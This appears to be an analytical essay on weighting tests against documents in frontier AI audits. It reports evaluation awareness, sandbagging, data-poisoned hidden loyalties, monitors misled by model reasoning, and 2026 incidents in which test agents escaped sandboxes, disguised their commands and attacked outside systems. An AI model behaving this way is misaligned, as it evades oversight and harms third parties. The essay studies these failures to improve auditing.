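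Records of good practice can't supply the missing evidence either. Suppose a company has used the same development method n times and succeeded every time. With no prior view, and assuming that the next project resembles the earlier ones, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give 86%, and twenty give 95%, which is decent but far too weak to support a claim about one-in-a-billion failures. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, though they judge that the improvement is not dramatic.

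Regulators have usually responded by certifying good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that did this, setting no numerical limits on software errors because no available method could support them. They object that the risk target stayed as strict as before while the evidence fell well short of it. They suggest designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't have to meet such a strict target, for example by adding separate safety mechanisms. British nuclear guidelines took this approach and never let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

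Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, kept their main argument but denied having set any universal limit, because what testing can show depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. They were more disappointed that, after 20 years, there was still little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked, even among engineers who relied on IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, that standard highly recommends statistical testing for validation at its strictest level, but also says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

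A weighted score is subject to both limits for the catastrophic harms that frontier AI audits are supposed to address. A developer could earn 95 points for tests and 95 for documents, and the auditor would still have little evidence about a failure that happens once in ten million uses.

### Adjusting the mix to each developer

Financial auditors also combine a review of controls with direct tests, and their standard model contains no weights. It multiplies three risks:

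audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the accounts would contain a serious error if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch such an error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's direct tests also miss it. The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, assesses the first two risks, and solves for the third. Better controls let her accept more detection risk and do less direct testing.

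Applied to Larkfield, inherent risk would be the chance that a new filter misses at least 1% of harmful requests, and control risk would be the chance that the release committee lets it through. Suppose that the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 80%. If she has good evidence that the committee stops three bad filters in four, control risk is 25%, and

detection risk = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.25) = 25%

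A filter that misses 1% of requests has a 25% chance of blocking 138 in a row, so 138 clean requests would be enough. But Larkfield's committee approved a model before it had the results. If the auditor decides she can't rely on the committee at all, control risk is 100%, detection risk has to drop to 6.25%, and she needs 276 clean requests.

In a weighted average, good release records can offset a bad test result. In the audit-risk model, they reduce the amount of testing, but the filter still has to pass, and poor records lead to more testing instead of a lower score. Financial auditors also have to test controls before relying on them, and they directly test some of every significant part of the accounts, however good the controls appear. A frontier AI scheme should keep both rules, since a developer's written description of its release process doesn't show that its control risk is 25%.

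The model has a flaw that would matter at a risky developer. It gives the chance that a bad filter arises and nobody catches it, but an auditor who has just seen a clean test wants to know the chance that this filter is bad. If good filters always pass, that chance is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%, with strong controls. With no reliance on controls, it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, more than three times as high, even though both audits met the same 5% target. To bring the second developer down to 6%, the auditor would need 414 clean requests instead of 276.

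Multiplying the risks also assumes that the auditor's tests fail independently of the company's controls. If both use the same list of attacks, they will miss the same things, and the true audit risk will be higher than 5%.

### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Nobody knows these probabilities for frontier AI. To measure them, we would need one group of developers already known to have adequate safeguards and another known to lack them, so that we could see how often each passes. We have neither. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe assigning the numbers as a "huge difficulty" even in their simple examples, and Littlewood and Wright's model requires twelve of them. Dividing developers into adequate and inadequate is also a simplification. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that safety claims often take a yes-or-no form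 that the evidence can't fully support.

Some engineers would therefore give probability a smaller role or none. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat it as one of four ways to judge an argument, along with the argument's logic, the objections to it and the risks it leaves open. Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect refuse to apply probability to design faults at all, because they believe numbers invite self-delusion.

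Their reply is that people who disagree about which practices give better assurance are already disagreeing about probabilities. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, in *Confidence*, likewise argue that a proper assessment of risk requires a figure for how confident the assessor is. The reply has particular force against fixed weights, because anyone who publishes a split and presents the total as evidence of safety has taken a position on these probabilities without stating it. The position can be worked out. Keep the document rates from the first example, let adequate safeguards pass the tests 95% of the time, and assume independence:

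| Split between testing and documents | How often inadequate safeguards must pass the tests for the split to be right |
|---|---|
| 50:50 | 76% |
| 60:40 | 56% |
| 70:30 | 23% |
| 80:20 | 1.4% |

A committee that prefers 70:30 to 60:40 is in effect claiming that bad safeguards pass about a quarter of the time rather than more than half. It might have other reasons, such as wanting developers to spend more on filters than on paperwork. That is a legitimate use of weights, but the score then measures how well developers responded to the incentive, and an insurer shouldn't read it as a probability of safety.

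Some of these rates can be measured, at least for filters. An auditor could build ten flawed versions of a filter, run her test on each, and count how many pass. If three did, her estimate would be 30%, but with ten filters the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 65%. The matching weight on testing would range from 56% to 76%, even if she knew all the other rates exactly. She could estimate the document rates by planting faults in release records, though planted faults might be easier to spot than the ones a developer tries to hide.

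## Whether the split suits learned models

An engineer can build deliberately faulty filters and know how each one fails. The large model behind the filter is harder to study this way, because nobody programmed its behaviour directly and it may detect that it is being tested.

### What records prove about ordinary software

Makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, guidance that aviation regulators accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Suppose an autopilot must disconnect when the pilot pushes the controls with more than a set force. Engineers break this requirement into smaller ones, write code and tests for each, and record the links between them, a practice called traceability. A reviewer can then trace a requirement to the code that meets it, or a line of code back to the requirement it serves. Engineers must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. For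 the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Traceability lets reviewers use development records as evidence of how a system will behave. For example, a reviewer who reads the line of code that compares the pilot's force with the limit can predict what the autopilot will do at any force, even if the engineers tested only three forces.

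Training breaks this link. Larkfield's engineers write the program that trains the model, choose the data and decide which answers to reward. Training then adjusts billions of weights to make those answers more likely. No single weight corresponds to "refuse to help with weapons". Even with a perfect record of every step, Larkfield could not be sure how the model would answer a request nobody has tried. Measuring how much code the tests exercise doesn't help either. Nearly every prompt runs through the same arithmetic, so a handful of prompts would cover most of the code but give almost no evidence of how the model behaves.

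Larkfield also has a lot of ordinary software, such as the permissions that protect the weights and the switch that puts the filter in front of the model. Auditors can tell how those parts will behave by reading the code. A single split for the whole company therefore treats them the same as the learned components, whose behaviour auditors can't predict from records.

### Rebuilding the link through data

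The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform well enough on inputs it has not seen. For a system that spots runways, developers define the conditions in which it will operate, such as weather, light and distance. They then show that the data cover those conditions, record how they trained the model, and test it on data they set aside. They verify the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware, because the conversion can change its outputs. An independent reviewer checks the data and the training.

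AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, does something similar in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a written argument about what that evidence supports. For example, if a car must detect pedestrians at 50 metres, the data must include enough pedestrians at that distance, some of them partly hidden.

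| Question | Conventional software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Where does a behaviour come from? | Code linked to a requirement | Data and training choices linked to a requirement |
| Have the tests covered enough? | They exercise every requirement and the relevant code | They sample all the defined operating conditions |
| Could the developer have tuned it to the tests? | A reviewer can look for this in the code | A separate team keeps the verification data |

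The new link is weaker than the old one because good coverage of the data makes good behaviour more likely but doesn't let a reviewer work out the answer to a particular input. Both methods also need someone to define the operating conditions. Larkfield could do this fairly well for its filter by listing kinds of harm, languages and ways of phrasing a request, but not for a general-purpose model that will receive whatever people type.

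Still, an auditor could use either method as a list of records to request. Both methods combine tests and documents, since a test result is part of the same argument as the data records that show which conditions it covers.

### The case for giving tests more weight

If an auditor can't predict from records what a model has learned, the auditor has to run the model. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals. No company would write that behavior into a policy, so an auditor who read only policies would miss it.

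Tests can also lead to improvements. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after it misbehaved, then built new tests from the failures it had seen. By the company's own account, doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour after deployment, as it should if the tests reflect real use.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve a long-term goal. A documentary review could hardly have supported that conclusion.

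The argument is sound about documents. The case for shifting their weight to tests depends on models behaving the same way in tests as they do in use.

### When a model recognises the test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On transcripts of AI agents at work, it scored 0.95. The models also guessed "test" too often.

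*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study with twelve models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 89% of the time. Asking every model the same fixed questions could understate a model's score by up to 0.08. About 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations came from which model had written them.

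These studies measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. They don't show that models think about this unprompted or act on it. But a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test doesn't need to be right every time, because mistaking a real conversation for a test only makes it behave well there too.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment in training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 kinds of test, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Covert behaviour fell when the researchers increased this awareness and rose when they reduced it, and they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*,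 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a related finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its internal signals of test awareness. OpenAI accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Developers now report on test awareness in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports that Mythos 5 can be aware of a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions misses some cases. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they recognised whom they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found test awareness in two Chinese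 models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in late 2026. In 43% of the model's automated behavioural audits, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission for anyone setting weights, because an auditor needs that estimate to correct a test score.

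OpenAI has measured the effect more directly. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of OpenAI's coding tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Unexpectedly, all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

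The model's success rate depended on the purpose it attributed to the test. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it wrongly thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the right purpose raised the success rate and stating a wrong one lowered it. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately, so part of the gap may come from harder test cases. Their experiment with stated purposes is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that matching.

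A small test of another company's model gave the more worrying result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, given a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and used the most revealing prompt from earlier research, and the paper calls its findings very tentative.

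The two results are compatible. The line in peralice's prompt said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hints at the right answer, whereas Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement gave no such hint. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also urges evaluators to report how models interpret a test instead of one overall rate of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reaches a similar view. Recognising a test can therefore raise or lower a model's score, so an auditor can't assume that the score makes the model look better than it is.

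### When a model may be hiding its ability

Sandbagging particularly threatens capability tests because a low score on dangerous tasks allows a developer to use lighter safeguards. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers several causes. A person could instruct the model to underperform, or the model could do so by itself, either because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly or because it has a misaligned aim, such as improving its chances of deployment.

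*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five versions of an open model. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits. A blue team of three or four people, who knew none of this, had to identify the sandbaggers. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, be no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was, and give clear evidence for each accusation.

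In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly classifying all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than guessing would get on average.

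Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from the same test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training before capability tests, whether or not anyone suspects the model.

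The game had only one blue team, and the sandbagging models had been trained to underperform. A model that underperformed without such training might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, or the remedy might not work on it. The results can't provide a general detection rate, but they show that an auditor can still know less than she thinks after 160 hours of expert work.

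### The case for giving the organisation more weight

Even if a model never noticed a test, no auditor could try enough conditions. PropensityBench, a set of 5,874 tasks, gives an agent a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. Sehwag and Siegel report in *Crumbling Under Pressure* (2025) that models chose the harmful method in 18.6% of cases on average without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. OpenAI's o3 chose it 2.2% of the time without pressure. Under maximum pressure, its rate was 10.5% when the harmful tool had an honest label and 40.3% when it had an innocent-sounding name.

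The models are now old, and the benchmark is deliberately harsh, since the safe method never works. But an auditor who had tested o3 only under neutral conditions would have recorded 2.2%, a result accurate only for those conditions. Advocates of organisational evidence argue that the auditor would learn more by checking how the company looks for conditions that cause failures, who can stop a release, and what staff do when a new failure appears, because a good process can respond to failures that nobody has tested for yet.

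Test results also go out of date sooner than findings about governance, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given nothing. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He is exaggerating, but his point is a problem for any scheme that awards points for supplying files.

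The reply is that Larkfield's staff don't know what the model has learned either. Much of their knowledge comes from tests, so when minutes show that a committee approved a model because it passed, any flaw in the test also weakens the minutes as evidence. An auditor who gives separate credit for the test result and for the decision based on it counts the same evidence twice. Organisational evidence adds most when it comes from sources other than tests, such as customer complaints or the way staff handled an earlier failure.

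### The case against having only two categories

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to have access to a model's weights, permission to train the model further, and information about its development, such as data, code and the company's own test results. Their argument was mostly about what this extra access would make possible, which researchers have since tested.

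In a 2025 exercise led by Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from a single model. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

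Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, separated the two more clearly. They trained small models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held certain views. When users met this condition, the models did so 55.5% to 77% of the time. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

The researchers then varied what an auditor knew. Without the politician's name, five black-box techniques detected nothing, even when the auditor knew which users would trigger the behaviour. All 3,150 responses, across seven models, were clean. If those responses had been independent and typical of the conversations that mattered, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below about 0.1%. When the auditor knew the name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was still only 17%.

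Reading the training data worked better. Another AI model rated conversations for concern in random samples of 100. When one conversation in eight was poisoned (planted to create the loyalty), the reviewer gave its top rating to seven conversations, five of which were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, it gave that rating to three, one of which was poisoned. Those samples would contain about twelve and three poisoned conversations on average, so the reviewer gave its top rating to roughly a third to two-fifths of them, and finding even one would justify an investigation.

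A frontier developer's data would be much harder to search. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simpler kind of trigger. If those documents were among 100 million, a random sample of 100 would include one about 0.025% of the time. Software could read everything, but this reviewer also gave its top rating to about 2% of harmless conversations, which would mean about two million false alarms at that scale. More sophisticated attackers might avoid suspicious-looking data.

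A training record is a document, but reviewing it has little in common with reading a release policy. Evidence from inside a model doesn't fit well under either technical testing or documentary review. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that Mythos 5 represented its destructive actions as transgressive while it carried them out. Neither the actions nor any policy could have shown this. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also flagged harmless models, and the blue team struggled to decide when to trust the probes. Internal evidence is therefore promising as a reason to investigate further, but too unreliable to settle a result.

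Deployment data are also missing from the usual split. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a method that replays recent real conversations through a new model before its release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, the method predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in eight of eleven comparisons, and better than a set of challenging prompts did in all four comparisons. The new models identified the replays as tests about as rarely as they did real conversations. However, Infobae reports that a model can detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses.

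OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see this evidence, because the conversations are private. An independent auditor may therefore have to rely on a summary from the developer or work on the developer's premises. Chiodo also wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt has doubts about having people evaluate a sample of real conversations, because this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

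OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. These audits can find problems that fixed tests miss, but their results depend on the auditors' methods and resources and don't show how common a problem is in real use, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* notes.

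Reproducing the developer's own tests also falls between the categories, since the auditor runs a test to check a document. In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. The pilot shows that a second organisation can run such tests, though a rival has its own interests.

The outside assessors that OpenAI appointed in November 2026 are already working across the split between technical testing and documentary review. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months to examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Only the second is a conventional testing claim, while the others require training records, deployment logs and a check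 on the monitoring. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

All of this evidence could fit into two categories, with probes and repeated tests under testing, and training records and deployment logs under documents. That would be harmless if each item had its own weight within its category. But if a scheme only assigns 60% to testing as a whole, an auditor with only black-box access can base the entire 60% on responses to prompts. Extra categories would at least expose the gap, but they would also need more weights that nobody has measured, and an auditor using six overlapping categories could count the same flaw six times. It seems better to require certain kinds of evidence than to divide the percentages more finely.

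### What a passed or failed test is worth

The effect of test recognition depends on which way it changes a model's behaviour. If unsafe models behave well only when tested, a pass loses most of its value, which is why the split between testing and documents in the earlier example moved from 68:32 to 47:53. A failure is still strong evidence that a model is unsafe, because few safe models fail. Anyone using peralice's prompt with its warning line would have seen about a fifth as much misbehaviour from Fable 5.2 as without the line.

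Hsu and Arnesen's finding instead makes a failure weaker evidence that a developer is inadequate. At the original rates, 95% of adequate developers and 30% of inadequate ones pass. If models misread the purpose of the test and this lowered the pass rate of adequate developers to 75%, a failure would cut the odds that a developer is adequate to about a third (0.25/0.70 = 0.36) rather than a fourteenth. A pass would multiply the odds by 2.5 rather than 3.17, and the split would become 52:48.

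If both problems occurred together, 75% of adequate developers and 80% of inadequate ones would pass. A pass would slightly lower the odds that a developer is adequate, and a failure would raise them by a quarter. No sensible scheme would reward a developer for failing, so the auditor would have to change the test. She can look for the problem by running the test with and without a line that states its purpose. If the results differ a lot, neither should get full weight.

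An auditor who didn't know the politician's name learned nothing from a pass in Lamerton and Roger's tests for hidden loyalties, because altered and unaltered models passed equally often. A confirmed failure in those tests would have been strong evidence, since the unaltered models never failed. Failures were no longer strong evidence in automated audits that supplied both the name and the trigger, where the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of 20 audits, compared with 40% for its altered version. An auditor therefore needs to run the same test on a model she trusts before treating a failure as proof.

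Because a model may be sandbagging, a low score on a capability test is weak evidence of safety unless the auditor could first train the model on correct examples. A high score on dangerous tasks remains strong evidence of capability if the auditor has ruled out cheating and leaked answers, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. Accusations of sandbagging can be unreliable. In the first phase of the game, the blue team flagged one of two sandbaggers and all three harmless models, so a flag was, if anything, evidence that a model was harmless.

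The PropensityBench results show that a pass applies only to the conditions tested. A failure under pressure shows that the model can behave badly, but the auditor still has to ask how often users would create that much pressure. A pass no longer applies once the model changes, but a failure should stand until the company fixes the fault and the model passes new tasks of the same kind. The tasks should be new because engineers might have trained the model on the old ones.

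## What the 2026 incidents show about each kind of evidence

In 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. The developers later published what went wrong, so these cases help show which evidence could have exposed the problem beforehand: a test of the model, a test of the environment it ran in, a check of the records, or an interview.

### The attack on Hugging Face

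In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. But agents left each other messages in a shared store of software packages, reached the internet through that store, and used leaked credentials to break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

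OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents off course. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The package store also had unknown security flaws, and training had rewarded some similar behaviour.

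OpenAI had several warnings:

- **8 May:** during training, an agent whose task needed files it couldn't reach tried to get to the internet through the package store.
- **26 May:** other agents succeeded. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
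- **5 July:** after the store crashed, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

An auditor who read the June and July incident files before the tests resumed would have had good reason to object. Interviews might have revealed the problem even earlier, but only with the right people, such as the team that saw the activity in May. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance in early July.

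A review of written procedures would probably have reassured an auditor, since OpenAI had monitoring software and on-call staff. The software did raise an alert, but the weak point was the decision that followed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could test the software by replaying the July transcripts, but would need an unannounced drill to find out whether staff stop the run.

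Testing the environment might also have worked, since anyone trying to pass a message between two supposedly isolated agents would have had a fair chance of finding the shared store. Finding the unknown flaws would have been harder. The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed some routes but missed others. A tester who retried only the old routes on 7 July would have passed the environment, and agents escaped from it the next day.

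Testing the product that customers use would have revealed little. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software of its commercial coding tool cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. To see the problem, an auditor would have needed to test the research model on impossible tasks, in very long runs and without the usual safeguards.

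### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online.

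Here the documents were wrong. An auditor who read the exercise's instructions would have concluded that it was sealed off, and staff at both companies would probably have agreed, because neither company knew about the misconfiguration. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine would have exposed the problem within minutes.

The transcripts would also have exposed it. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest had happened in April. US Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

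A random sample could easily have missed the three incidents, though. They involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A sample of 1,000 runs would have included at least one of the six about 4% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 about 36% of the time. The search was quick because Anthropic knew what to look for.

In August, while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation that METR had not yet started, Anthropic found a set that its first scan had missed. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

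### Why the model kept going

The open connection doesn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked real systems despite strong signs that they were real. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

After Anthropic built such a scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. A model test could therefore have exposed the problem if somebody had thought of the scenario. But the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

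The choice of scenario also affects which model looks worst. In a second set of tests, an agent had to probe or break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it works in, to complete the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. In the hacking scenario, Sonnet 4.6 caused severe harm in only 27% of runs. An auditor who ran only the sandbox test would have worried more about Sonnet 4.6, even though Mythos 5 did worse in the hacking scenario.

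Anthropic's development records contained a weaker warning. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with practice tasks that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now considers removing the practice tasks a mistake. An auditor who read these records could have asked for more tests but would have struggled to justify blocking the release on the evidence available at the time.

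### Which checks might have worked

A fourth failure at Anthropic involved a misuse control. Its filters against biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testers could have found this with a single forbidden request if they had sent it from a contractor's account rather than a customer's.

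The judgements in this table are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody ran the full set of checks beforehand:

| Failure | Model test | Environment or configuration test | Record check | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face | Possible, with impossible tasks and long runs | Possible, although some flaws were unknown | Likely, from the June and July incident files | Likely with the team that saw the activity in May; unlikely with leaders |
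| Anthropic's exercises had internet access | Unlikely, unless the model tried to go online | Very likely | Likely, if aimed at outside connections | Unlikely, since both companies were mistaken |
| Mythos 5 attacked despite signs that its targets were real | Likely, but only in the right scenario | Unlikely | Weak warning in the development records | Possible, with staff who compared the two versions |
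| Anthropic's filters did not run on contractors' chats | Unlikely | Very likely, from a contractor's account | Likely, from filter logs | Possible |

The environment or configuration tests in the table are technical tests, but they don't measure a model's abilities or tendencies. An audit scheme that gave testing 70% of the grade but tested only the models could miss two of these four failures. A documentary review confined to policies would probably have missed all four. The useful records were incident files, transcripts and logs.

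### Records that mislead

Transcripts are weaker evidence when an agent can change them. ExploitGym agents worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, but an auditor would be wise to compare an agent's transcript with network records that the agent can't edit.

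The investigations also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for answers to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The amount of material made the question harder to settle. The outside team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

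A model's written reasoning can also mislead a reader. During the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, the monitor flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning isn't a general remedy, however. In another incident, the monitor flagged the run only because the model had written about the harm it had caused.

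Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had described their targets as part of an exercise. It withdrew that judgement after its researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue. The model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers could not have learned this from the original transcript alone.

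Questioning the model could not replace other evidence. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether its actions might have done harm, and it was more likely to acknowledge that they might have when told that no outside observer would see its reply.

### What AISI's tests predict

The UK's AI Security Institute has looked for this kind of conduct directly. In one set of tests, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent). In a separate simulation, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

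OpenAI's own propensity test had ranked the same two models in the opposite order, with rates of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. The tests used different tasks, and completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of Astra's higher rate at AISI may reflect greater ability. Still, two auditors who each saw only one of these results could have disagreed about which model needed tighter control.

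Such tests are most useful for predicting whether something will go wrong at least once under similar conditions. If each run independently had a 6.3% chance of an attack, the chance of seeing no attacks in 100 runs would be only about 0.15%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, so even a much lower attack rate would have been a reason to strengthen the sandbox beforehand.

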